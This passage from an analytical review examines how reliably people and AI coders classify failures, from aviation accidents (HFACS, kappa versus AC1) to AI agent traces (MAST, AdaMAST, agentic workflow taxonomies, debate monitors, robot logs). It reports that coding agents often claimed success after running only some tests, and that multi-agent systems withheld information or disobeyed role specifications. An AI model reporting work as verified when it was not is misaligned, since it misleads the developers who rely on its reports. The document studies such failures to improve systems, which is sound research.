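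Sorting failures by cause doesn't solve the problem if the coder has to guess the cause. Scott and Yampolskiy reprint a 1994 list by Peter Neumann that sorts computer failures by source. If nobody thought to require that the jaywalking system ignore pictures, the source is "requirements definition". If the requirement existed but the design couldn't meet it, the source is "system design", and if a check for pictures had a bug, it is "software implementation". The news report is compatible with all three, so careful coders could choose different categories.

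This kind of disagreement is a practical problem for designers because a wrong label can lead to a useless repair, as it could have with the X-ray model. If each category has its own remedy and only one remedy works, then when two coders choose different categories, at least one choice leads to the wrong repair.

### Agreement on the causes of accidents

Researchers have studied coder agreement for longer with human error than with AI failures. Much of the work on human error concerns the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a taxonomy of the causes of accidents. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* describes a version with 18 categories on four levels: the unsafe acts of operators, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. In theory, correcting a condition at any level breaks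 the chain of events that leads to the accident.

The level a coder chooses therefore affects the remedy they recommend. Suppose a tired pilot misreads an altitude. One coder might classify the tiredness as a precondition and recommend that pilots report when they are unfit to fly. Another might blame the supervisor who drew up the roster and recommend a limit on night shifts.

Published agreement figures for HFACS vary a lot. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers from 2001 to 2014 and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Wiegmann and Shappell developed HFACS, so they aren't neutral judges of it. In a later *Letter to the Editor* about the review, the reviewers said more cautiously that only some of the levels were acceptable and that differences in method could explain why.

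Individual studies illustrate the range:

- In Cohen, Cabrera and colleagues (2018), *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, three trained analysts sorted 1,137 disruptions to the work of a trauma centre and reached a kappa of 0.680.
- In O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, 22 military officers applied the US Department of Defense's version to one aviation incident. Their mean kappa, in a form for more than two coders, was 0.75.
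- In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, air traffic controllers and human factors specialists coded incidents from military air traffic control. Both groups showed low consensus on the categories.

These studies differ in their tasks as much as in their coders. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) used the most coders, 125 safety professionals from two-day HFACS workshops, and concludes that the system is reliable. They sorted 95 causal factors, five for each of 19 categories, which someone else had already picked out of accident reports. The coders only had to classify each cause. An investigator also has to decide what the causes were, and two investigators may disagree about that before they reach the categories.

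O'Connor and colleagues' result has a different weakness. The officers agreed strongly about which factors had not contributed to the incident. Most factors in a long list are irrelevant to any one incident, so coders can agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about the few that need a remedy.

### The dispute over the arithmetic

*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* also reports doubts about whether results from different studies can be compared. Comparison is difficult partly because researchers compute agreement in several ways, and the choice of method can change the conclusion.

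Suppose ten coders classify one cause of an accident. Six choose "supervision" and the other four each choose a different category. A researcher who reports the share of coders who chose the most popular category gets 60 per cent. A researcher who reports the share of pairs of coders who agree gets 33 per cent, because 15 of the 45 possible pairs match. If the other four had all chosen the same category, the first figure would still be 60 per cent, but the second would rise to 47 per cent.

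Correcting for chance is also controversial, especially for rare categories. In another invented example, two coders read 100 accident reports and each finds "poor supervision" in five, but only two reports are on both coders' lists. They agree on 94 reports, the two where both found it and the 92 where neither did. Agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37.

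Critics of kappa consider this too low a score for coders who agreed 94 per cent of the time. An alternative, Gwet's AC1, uses a different estimate of chance agreement. When there are two categories and the coders use the rarer one 5 per cent of the time on average, that estimate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095. AC1 is then (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.93. Researchers could therefore describe agreement on the same 100 reports as poor or excellent, depending on which statistic they use.

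For design, kappa is the more useful measure here. Someone who wants to reduce poor supervision needs to know which accidents involved it, and the two coders agreed on only two of the eight accidents that at least one of them had marked as involving it.

### The right answer and the reason for the wrong one

In 2026, studies of AI failures compared different kinds of coder. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, gave twelve language models school-level word problems in eleven languages. The language model Claude Sonnet 5, used as an automatic coder, then read each model's working and recorded evidence of several kinds of failure. The main one was "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it.

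About half of the 1,546 failures showed evidence of more than one kind. The software gave each failure a single label, so the label depended on the order of its checks. Across the six possible orders, the share of failures labelled compositional collapse ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 per cent, although the models' answers and the recorded evidence were the same.

Native speakers, one for each language, then read 179 of the transcripts. They and the automatic coder agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was right, with a kappa of 0.932. On the 142 answers that the speakers judged wrong, they also had to decide whether the failure was a collapse:

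| | Speaker: collapse | Speaker: no collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic coder: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Automatic coder: no collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142, or 50.7 per cent, when chance alone would produce 45.7 per cent. Kappa was 0.093.

Such a low figure could mean that the category is too vague or that one coder applies it oddly. To check, Beesetty had a second native speaker for each language judge the same 142 answers. On the 121 where the second speaker gave a definite verdict, the two speakers agreed with a kappa of 0.659. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the low figure was due to the automatic coder.

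Most of the disagreement between the coder and the speakers came from their instructions. The coder had to search every transcript for every kind of failure, and its definition of collapse included parts of the problem that the model had "invented". The speakers answered one yes-or-no question, with a narrower definition and an example. When Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the speakers' instructions, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers where both gave a definite verdict. However, both groups of speakers had seen the same example, so they may have agreed with each other partly because it led them to the same narrow reading.

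The disagreements also exposed a fault in the test. In one puzzle, the correct answer of 89 per cent depends on 702 puppies having spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted this detail. Without it, the answer is 11 per cent, the answer given in the Bengali transcripts. On the 32 transcripts of this puzzle in the two languages, the automatic coder found 27 collapses, while the two groups of speakers found 4 and 8. A designer who trusted the coder would have tried to improve the models' reasoning, although the fix was to restore two missing words to the translation.

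### Two people, fixed rules and two AI models

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, classified the failures of models that answer questions from supplied documents. The taxonomy follows the steps from document to answer. A "localization" failure means the model cited none of the relevant passages, and a "selection" failure means it cited only some of them or too many irrelevant ones. In an "integration" failure, the model cited the right passages but didn't combine them correctly. In a "conversion" failure, the passages supported the right answer, but the model gave a wrong value, name or format.

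Two people, one of them Xia, independently labelled 300 failures with these four categories, a fifth for unreadable output and a sixth for ambiguous cases. They agreed on 213, for a kappa of 0.588. On the other 87, at least one of them would have sent a designer to the wrong step. They then settled their disagreements without seeing the labels that a set of fixed rules had assigned. The rules matched the final labels on 154 of the 300, for a kappa of 0.355.

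The biggest gap was in integration failures, with 74 under the rules but only 16 in the final human labels. In both integration and conversion failures, the model has the right passages but gives a wrong answer, so software that measures only the overlap between passages can't easily tell them apart. But someone who followed the rules would have spent a lot of effort on helping the model combine passages, when the human labelers judged the last step, from passage to answer, to be a more common problem. Xia therefore uses the automatic labels only to describe overall patterns, not to identify the true cause of individual failures.

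*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as coders of agents' traces. The agents played text adventures, moved through simulated houses, did science experiments, shopped and planned trips. For each failure, the coders had to mark the steps where it happened, choose a failure mode, and judge whether it was a "core" failure that seriously harmed the result.

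Kappa for the failure mode ranged from 0.230 on BabyAI, a navigation task, to 0.641 on shopping. These figures probably overstate agreement, because both models started from the same rule-generated draft and Huang and colleagues counted a failure only if both models called it core and marked largely the same steps. For example, if one model marks steps 10 to 19 and the other 15 to 24, they share 5 of the 15 steps that either marked. Because that is less than half, Huang and colleagues would exclude the failure from the calculation, even though the models disagree about where it happened. A human expert later settled conflicts over the core failures.

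The three studies compare different pairs of coders, so their figures answer different questions.

| Study | Who was compared | What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beesetty | AI model and people | Whether the answer was right | 0.932 |
| Beesetty | AI model and people | Whether the failure was a collapse | 0.093 |
| Beesetty | Two groups of people | Whether the failure was a collapse | 0.659 |
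| Xia | Two people | Which of six labels fitted | 0.588 |
| Xia | Fixed rules and people | Which of six labels fitted | 0.355 |
| Huang and colleagues | Two AI models | Which failure mode fitted | 0.230 to 0.641 |

Agreement between people indicates whether a definition is clear enough to share. Agreement between people and an automatic coder indicates whether the coder can replace them, which matters when there are thousands of traces to read. Agreement between two AI models is the hardest to interpret, because the models may make the same mistakes. In Beesetty's study, a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached a kappa of 0.333 with the original automatic coder but less than 0.1 with either group of speakers. Without the speakers' labels for comparison, the kappa of 0.333 would have looked like modest support for the original coder's labels.

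Percentage agreement needs even more care, because it can be high mostly on account of codes that neither coder used. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic coder agreed with two people 88.0 per cent of the time on average, slightly more than the people agreed with each other (86.8 per cent). The coders applied 17 error codes to 42 traces, and a trace could have several codes. If each code counts as present or absent, two coders who each give a trace two codes, with only one in common, also reach 88 per cent agreement. They disagree about two codes and agree about the other 15, 14 of which neither used.

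### What raises agreement

Coders usually agree more on broad categories than on specific ones, but designers usually need to know the specific problem. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers reached a kappa of 0.95 on the type of incident and 0.82 on the more detailed question of what had gone wrong. *Getting the whole story*, a study of reports of unsafe care, found the same pattern in patients' complaints, with an AC1 of 0.69 for broad areas of care and 0.55 for specific problems.

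Agreement depends on more than the number of categories. In BenchTrace, the two models reached 0.525 on the science task, which has 15 failure modes, but only 0.433 on trip planning, which has 4. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores for BabyAI and the text adventures to more complex taxonomies, yet those taxonomies have only 9 and 6 modes. Perhaps the definitions overlap more in those tasks, since categories that are hard to tell apart can cause disagreement even when there are few of them.

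Clear decision rules are another remedy, and Beesetty's experiment with the instructions is good evidence that wording matters. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity* counts a category as present in a Korean accident report only if the report explicitly identifies a matching problem as a cause or contributor. This strict rule should make coders more consistent, but it also means they repeat the investigators' conclusions. If an investigator overlooked poor maintenance, every coder who follows the rule will leave it out too.

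Coders can also practise together. The two patient-safety researchers classified 20 investigations jointly before classifying 40 separately for the test. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, one researcher coded 300 reports and discussed them with a second until they agreed. The second then independently coded a tenth of the remaining reports, and kappa was 0.73. Such discussions can clear up confusion, but they can also produce habits that aren't in the written definitions, so a designer in another hospital who has only the definitions may sort the same reports differently.

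Revising a taxonomy after a trial can improve coders' agreement on some categories and reduce it on others. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* describes a tool for sorting errors of communication, leadership and judgement in the deaths of surgical patients. After the researchers refined it, kappa rose on five of six measures but fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on "situational awareness", which is roughly whether staff understood what was going on.

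The score also rises if researchers leave out the difficult cases. Beesetty's 0.659 excludes the 21 answers that the second speakers called unclear. It falls to 0.467 if all of these are counted as collapses, and to 0.650 if they are counted as "no collapse". Huang and colleagues checked a rule for deciding whether an agent had avoided an earlier mistake. They tested it only on the 132 of 180 cases where a person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already agreed, and it was correct in 81.8 per cent of them.

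Some of the highest scores also concern the easiest questions. The patient-safety researchers' 0.95 and 0.82 measure agreement on what happened to the patient. The study has no comparable score for the contributing factors, which matter most for prevention, because a single researcher coded them, with weekly meetings to settle unclear cases. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* calculated its kappa of 0.73 from only the first category of each report, because kappa assumes that every item has one category. The score therefore excludes any disagreement about second or third categories.

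Even a perfect kappa on causes would show only that the coders draw the same conclusion from the same report. If the report is wrong about the cause, the coders will be wrong too. Designers can test whether a category identifies a cause by making the change it suggests and checking whether the failure stops, as Byrne and Davis did with the tracker game.

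## Taxonomies drawn from the traces of AI agents

Developers of AI agents can run this kind of test more easily than most accident investigators can. They have a trace of every step, can change an agent's instructions in minutes, and can then rerun the same tasks. Several groups of researchers have built failure taxonomies from traces, and some have measured whether agents do better with one.

### MAST

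*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers systems in which several agents share a task. In ChatDev, for example, language models play the programmers, reviewers and testers of a software company. Six experts read more than 200 traces from seven such systems. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which coders describe what they see without a preset list, then turn recurring descriptions into categories. Their agreement was high for a list of this length, with a kappa of about 0.88.

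| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
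| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The team then used a language model for most of the labelling. According to the blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, it matched human labels with 94 per cent accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the full collection has 1,642 traces. It also links the three groups to places where a designer can add a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for deciding that the work is done.

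Within a group, the type of failure is a weaker guide to the remedy. If an agent ignored another agent's input, it may have received too many messages, a confusing message, or an instruction to trust its own answer, and each of these causes needs a different repair.

After diagnosing ChatDev's failures, the MAST team also changed its hierarchy of roles and the way its agents checked their work, then measured whether the pattern of failures shifted. They concluded that better design leaves room for improvement, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their view that better models will be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy". They studied models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so their claim about better models was partly a forecast.

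Some of the fourteen modes are much more strongly associated with failure than others. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66 per cent of failed traces and 14 per cent of successful ones. It would have a sensitivity index of 0.76 as a predictor of failure. But checking comes late in a task, and an agent that approves a wrong final answer has by definition failed. The category therefore largely overlaps with the outcome and gives a designer little warning.

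### How AdaMAST builds a taxonomy

Some of the MAST researchers decided that no general list could cover all the failures of a particular system, because some failures are specific to certain kinds of system. For example, only a system with a reviewer agent can fail because the reviewer approved bad work, and only a physics agent is likely to produce results that violate a law of physics. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, a procedure that uses language models to build a separate taxonomy for each system from its traces. AdaMAST sorts failures by where a developer would repair them.

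| Place of the repair | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The software around the agents | The final answer is in the wrong format |
| An agent's role | The coordinator combines conflicting answers badly |
| Task knowledge | A derivation is consistent but violates a physical law |

The procedure has four stages:

1. A language model reads a sample of traces and works out the subject, the agents' roles and recurring signs of trouble, such as loops and tool errors.
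2. It proposes failure modes for each place of repair. It can start from general ideas about software and task knowledge, but keeps them only if the traces support them. Role failures come from the traces alone.
3. It merges duplicates and drops modes that lack evidence. In 203 recorded uses of the procedure, the median list shrank from 24 modes to 20.
4. Four AI coders apply the list to five traces that the procedure has set aside. The list passes if their average kappa on broad areas of failure is at least 0.75 and its coverage is at least 0.70. If not, the procedure merges, adds or renames modes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

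The final stage is a lenient test. The coders first agree on which errors a trace contains, so the kappa probably leaves out disagreement about that. The procedure also allows repeated revisions to a list until it passes. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that passing shows only that coders can apply the list consistently, not that it is correct.

The test of correctness used TRAIL, a set of 117 traces that four software engineers had labelled with 20 hand-made categories. Four AI coders labelled the same traces, once with TRAIL's categories and once with 29 that AdaMAST had generated. Their agreement with the engineers, measured by kappa, was 0.516 with the hand-made list and 0.682 with AdaMAST's. The higher agreement with AdaMAST's list is surprising because the engineers had used the hand-made one.

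However, these figures cover only three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system. On the 20 specific categories, kappa was about 0.34. The 0.682 was also calculated by counting an area as present if any one of the four coders marked it. Kappa falls to 0.500 if at least two coders must mark it, but rises to 0.725 if they must also point to evidence and discuss their answers. AdaMAST's categories seem to help AI coders find the right area, but the specific failure remains hard to identify.

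### Gains from one task to ten

Cemri and colleagues then tested whether agents do better with a taxonomy. The agents had to fix the 50 real problems in open-source software that make up SWE-bench Verified Mini. They worked in SWE-agent or Claude Code, two programs that let a language model edit and run code. At set points they paused to review their recent steps, with or without a list of failures to look for.

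| Help at the checkpoints | SWE-agent with GPT-5, one run | Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 (50%) | 96 of 150 (64.0%) |
| Free-text reflection | 30 of 50 (60%) | Not tested |
| MAST | 34 of 50 (68%) | 101 of 150 (67.3%) |
| AdaMAST | 35 of 50 (70%) | 106 of 150 (70.7%) |

On SWE-agent, MAST and AdaMAST differ by one task in a single run, which could easily be chance. Free-text reflection accounts for half of the ten-task gain, and MAST for most of the rest. These results provide reasonable evidence that giving an agent a list of failures helps, but very little evidence that tailoring the list helps further.

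Claude Code solved five more tasks with AdaMAST than with no list in the first run, four more in the second and one more in the third. The number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose only from 27 to 28, although Cemri and colleagues say that AdaMAST turned occasional successes into reliable ones.

It's also unclear whether the agents improved by avoiding the failures on their lists. An AI annotator used AdaMAST's list to label failures in the first run on Claude Code. It found 51 failures by agents without a list, 36 by agents with MAST and 48 by agents with AdaMAST, even though the agents with AdaMAST solved the most tasks.

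On SWE-agent, the effect depended on the type of failure. "Unclean patch contents", meaning unwanted material in the submitted repair, was the main failure in 13 cases without a list and in none with AdaMAST. "Ad-hoc validation only" rose from 12 cases to 14. Both names suggest a remedy, but an agent can delete unwanted material more easily than it can think of a better test.

The most common failure on Claude Code was reporting success after running only some of the tests, which agents did in 61 of 150 sessions. It predicted session failure poorly, with a sensitivity index of only 0.56, since 36 of those 61 sessions succeeded anyway. Changing too much of the program was a much more reliable sign, since 11 of the 12 sessions where it happened failed. Its index was still only 0.60, because it happened in just 11 of the 51 failed sessions.

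Taxonomies can also guide a redesign of the whole system. In another experiment, a language model repeatedly rewrote the code of a group of agents that solved mathematics problems, each time after receiving a diagnosis of the previous version. The original design solved 84.6 per cent of 655 new problems. Redesign using free-text feedback raised this to 87.9 per cent, using MAST to 89.5 per cent, and using AdaMAST to 91.9 per cent. One diagnosis was that the coordinator combined conflicting answers badly. In response, the next design's checking step gave sound answers a higher score, instead of only accepting or rejecting answers as before.

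This is the best evidence that AdaMAST's diagnoses lead to useful changes, though each kind of feedback was tested in only one run. Smaller experiments suggest that the form of the taxonomy matters less than the diagnosis. Sorting failures by where they would be repaired, rather than giving a flat list, added 3.3 percentage points on one benchmark (equivalent to one of its 30 problems) and 1.7 on another, but neither gain was statistically conclusive. A prose summary of the same diagnosis did at least as well as the named categories.

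Cemri and colleagues also asked two language models to read an agent's runs and judge whether each run had succeeded. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which is calculated in the same way as the sensitivity index. On mathematics, the smaller model scored 0.900 with no information about past failures and at best 0.925 with a taxonomy. On command-line tasks, it scored 0.840 without a taxonomy and at best 0.820 with one. When the models had to go through the taxonomy item by item, their scores on mathematics fell by 0.13 to 0.24. The models found real faults in successful runs and wrongly concluded that those runs had failed.

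### Lists for six domains

If the same failures kept occurring everywhere, AdaMAST would produce much the same list for every system. Cemri and colleagues compared the lists for six domains, among them competitive programming, science questions and a simulated marketplace. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index:

J = number of modes on both lists / number of different modes on either list

The average J over all pairs of domains was 0.14, which means that on average 14 per cent of the modes in two combined lists appear in both. It is often misread as the share of each list that also appears in the other. If two lists have 16 modes each and 4 in common, they contain 28 different modes, so J is 4/28, or 0.14, although each list shares a quarter of its modes with the other.

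Even a quarter is a small share. The overlap rises to 0.50 when the researchers reduce each list to broad families, such as "the agent repeats itself" or "the answer is in the wrong format", which a general list could include. But a general list is unlikely to include "negotiation leverage failure", which AdaMAST found in the marketplace. Designers can therefore use a general list to choose areas to examine, but they have to find most of the specific failures in their own system.

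Some of the difference between lists may come from the procedure. A language model can give the same failure two names, or list different failures each time it processes the same traces. Researchers could separate these effects from real differences between domains by building several lists from the same system and measuring their overlap. If that overlap were also low, the 0.14 would be much weaker evidence that the domains differ.

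The low overlap is also hard to reconcile with how well general lists work. MAST came within one task of AdaMAST on SWE-agent. In another test, an AI judge used a taxonomy to pick the best of five finished attempts at command-line tasks. On one system, it picked a successful attempt 73.0 per cent of the time with a taxonomy made for those tasks and 74.2 per cent of the time with one made for olympiad mathematics. The judge also relied on general signs such as error counts, which probably explains why the mathematics taxonomy did no harm. Specific modes may describe a system more accurately without much changing what the judge or the agent does.

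### Failures outside the agents

An agent can also fail because of something it doesn't control. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, October 2026) presents a taxonomy of 65 failure types, based on 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub. It also records the stage of the work, the ability involved, and whether the failure came from the agent, its surroundings or both.

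The last of these is the most useful for repairs. Suppose an agent's call to an outside service fails. The trace may show the same failed call whether the agent made up part of the request or sent a correct request while the service was down. If the agent made up part of the request, the developer should improve the agent's instructions or check its requests. Neither change would help with an outage, which the developer needs a way to detect.

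When Li and colleagues matched their failure types to MAST's, 63 per cent of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. This share is uncertain, because a closer look at 50 cases put it at 78 per cent, whereas matching by type had given 66 per cent for the same cases. Failures of outside services and tools made up 26.3 per cent of the GitHub cases but only 2.8 per cent of those from papers. People may report such failures on GitHub because they are easy to see, so the figures don't show how common these failures are in use. Still, a designer who relied on research papers could easily overlook them.

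Li and colleagues finalised their new taxonomy, then collected 69 failures from papers published later, and 68 of them fitted. This does not mean the taxonomy predicted them, because a type like "External API/tool failure" will fit next year's outages whichever service goes down. The list also includes general types for failures whose details are unknown, which makes high coverage easier to achieve. Two people who independently labelled a sample of GitHub failures agreed on the type with a kappa of 0.65.

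There is some evidence that the cause assigned to a failure tends to match where developers repair it. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures from the most common combination of stage and ability, and 17 had a visible repair. In all ten cases where they had blamed something outside the agent, developers made the repair outside the agent. In the seven cases where they had blamed the agent, developers changed the agent in four and the configuration, framework or documentation in three. However, the records sometimes included the repair, so the coders may have assigned the cause partly by looking at what the developers had changed.

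### Warnings one round ahead

The taxonomies described so far were mostly used on finished runs, but a warning during a run could give the system time to correct itself. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried to produce such warnings for debates in which several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates. Language models summarised each debate, proposed labels and grouped them, and people checked the result. When annotators described failures in their own words without seeing the taxonomy, 93.4 per cent of the errors they identified fitted one of its specific labels.

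Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of them. Many failure taxonomies lack this comparison with successful cases.

| Error | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

A reasoning error therefore does not help predict whether a debate will fail. In most of the failed debates, the models agreed too early or kept misunderstanding the question. Someone who looked only at failed debates would have seen reasoning errors in a third of them and might have spent months trying to reduce the errors.

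For the warnings, Pitre and colleagues used 304 debates, half correct and half incorrect. They trained a model to predict, after each round, whether a particular error would begin in the next. The model used only the pattern of answers, such as whether the agents disagreed, changed their minds or became more confident, and not the text the agents wrote. The table gives the share of debates in which each method correctly predicted whether the error would occur.

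| Error | Never warn | Warn when agents disagree | Language model as judge | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| No recovery after a disagreement | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| No recovery after an "unknown" answer | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The trained model was the most accurate for all three errors, but for failed recovery after a disagreement it was only three percentage points more accurate than a system that never warns. The sensitivity index, which can be calculated from the other published figures, shows a similar pattern. Premature consensus occurred in 44 per cent of the debates. The model caught 69 per cent of these cases, and 60 per cent of its warnings were correct, so it gave false alarms in about 36 per cent of the debates without premature consensus. The index is therefore (0.69 + 1 − 0.36) / 2, or about 0.66. For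 the other two errors it is about 0.59 and 0.85.

The first of these scores is close to the 0.7 that the novices reached with SHERPA, and the last is well above it. But the novices worked from photographs and a description of the task, while this model had already seen the earlier rounds of the debate. The paper's introduction also claims "very high recall" for its monitors, but the model caught only 69 to 74 per cent of the errors. The simple rule of warning whenever agents disagree caught at least 96 per cent, but only because it warned about nearly every debate.

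These warnings are predictions because they count only if they come before the error begins. The taxonomy helped by defining errors specific enough to predict. Pitre and colleagues suggest matching each warning to a response, such as checking the evidence when premature consensus is likely, but they didn't test whether this would lead to more correct answers.

### Failure groups from robot logs

Researchers can sort robot failures in a similar way, using video instead of conversations. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, start from recordings of failures and keep only the frames around each failure where the scene changes noticeably. A model that handles both images and text explains what went wrong. A language model then groups the explanations, repeats this with differently worded instructions, and merges the results into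 one taxonomy.

They first tried this on 100 simulated failures of a kitchen robot, for which experts had already defined eight categories. An AI judge found that 76 per cent of the explanations agreed with the experts' and that the merged taxonomy covered all eight categories. On recordings of a real robot, only 57 per cent agreed. A taxonomy can evidently include the right groups even when many of the individual explanations are wrong, so it is good enough for deciding what to work on but not for explaining a particular accident.

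The more important test involved a robot that navigated a simulated office by camera. Its collisions fell into groups such as thin protruding objects, blank walls and narrow gaps. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 more training examples in places with these features and trained the robot further. Its failure rate fell from 46 to 18 per cent, compared with a fall to 34 per cent when the same number of examples came from all over the environment.

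That second figure makes this stronger evidence than exists for most taxonomies. Both robots received the same amount of extra data, a control that the WildDash experiment lacked, and the one whose data came from the failure groups improved more. The categories may still have been unnecessary. The researchers could have tested this by also collecting data wherever the robot had crashed, without grouping the crashes, and comparing the results.

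They also gave the groups to a language model that monitored the robot to warn of collisions. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of failures it caught with the share of its warnings that were right, and is 100 for a perfect monitor. Adding the groups raised the score from 67.4 to 77.2 in familiar surroundings. It also raised the score from 40.5 to 50.0 in a different building that the groups didn't come from, though the monitor was still much less reliable there.

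### Before there are any traces

All these methods improve a system that already runs. A designer who is still deciding how many agents to use, or whether one agent should check another's work, has no traces to learn from.

A prototype can narrow this gap. Cemri and colleagues built a taxonomy from five traces and used it to redesign a system for solving mathematics problems. The new design solved 60.0 per cent of 30 problems, compared with about 46.7 per cent for a redesign without a taxonomy. Taxonomies from 20 or 40 traces did no better, though with so few problems the differences may be due to chance. A team could therefore compile a list of failures before launch from an afternoon of test runs. But the list would contain only failures that the test tasks provoke, so it could miss one like the X-ray model's trouble with portable machines.

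Designers can also rule out some failures by looking at a system's plan. MAST's traces came from agents that shared a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that each keep a private record of the work. It concludes that three of MAST's modes (lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) don't arise in these systems. Other failures arise only in these systems, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs. A designer of such a system can therefore remove three likely false alarms from her list and add failures that MAST lacks.

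*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and suggests that it "appears feasible" to predict from a system's specification which MAST failures the system is most likely to have. The paper describes agents that worked in groups to estimate probabilities for prediction markets. In a group whose members criticised each other's answers, a correct minority view disappeared. In a group that worked as a chain, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both failures are plausible results of the designs, but the researchers matched them to MAST only after seeing them, and a third case fitted no category well. To test the idea, they could write down the failures they expect from each design, then run all the designs and count the hits and false alarms.

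Pitre and colleagues compared debate designs that differed in only one feature, so their results can support some such predictions. Giving agents a search tool reduced failures from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on questions that required several facts. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly change the overall failure rate, but the larger groups suppressed correct minority answers more often. Groups with one agent in charge switched back and forth between answers less, but were not right more often. A designer could use these results before building a system, for instance by planning a separate check of minority answers if she wants seven agents. However, the results come from debates about benchmark questions, and Pitre and colleagues warn that agents that work for a long time with files, tools and memory may fail in other ways.

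## Predicting failures from how a model was made or what a task demands

Pitre and colleagues' results can help a designer choose between debate designs, but they had to run each design and count its failures first. A researcher can also predict failures from a cause. The researcher makes a claim about how a system works or was made, uses it to predict where errors should be common and where rare, and then tests both predictions.

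Psychologists have long predicted human errors from how the mind works and what a task demands. The theory behind the post-completion error uses the limits of working memory to predict that people will tend to forget a step that remains after they have achieved their main goal. Theories of attention lead to similar predictions about what Norman called capture errors, in which a familiar habit takes over from a less familiar intention. For example, someone who means to drive to the shop may end up at the office because the two routes start on the same streets and her attention wandered at the junction. Such errors should mostly replace a rare action with a common one, and should occur mostly where the two share their first steps. A designer can use this prediction before anyone has made the error, by giving a rare procedure a different first step from the common one.

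### The argument from next-word prediction

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. The paper borrows the approach from cognitive science and illustrates it with birds. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and finds them again months later, while the scrub jay, a relative, depends much less on buried seeds. Someone who knew only this could have predicted that the nutcracker does better on tests of spatial memory.

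A language model's training task, training data and architecture are the equivalent of the bird's way of life. The models of 2023 learned mainly by predicting the next word of Internet text. They then went through a much shorter phase of training to match people's preferences, which McCoy and colleagues left out of their analysis. The researchers predicted that three things would make a task harder for such a model, even if the task follows a fixed rule and a person who knew the rule would find it equally easy with or without them.

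| What makes it harder | Easier version | Harder version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare task | Translating into ordinary Pig Latin | Translating into a rare variant of it | 42% and 23% |
| An unlikely answer | Reversing a list of words that gives a likely sentence | Reversing one that gives an unlikely sentence | 97% and 53% |
| An unlikely input | Putting a likely sentence into a simple cipher | Putting an unlikely sentence into it | 21% and 11% |

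The first prediction follows from practice, since a model meets more examples of common tasks during training. The second is less obvious. A model looks for the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule this probability is proportional to a product:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

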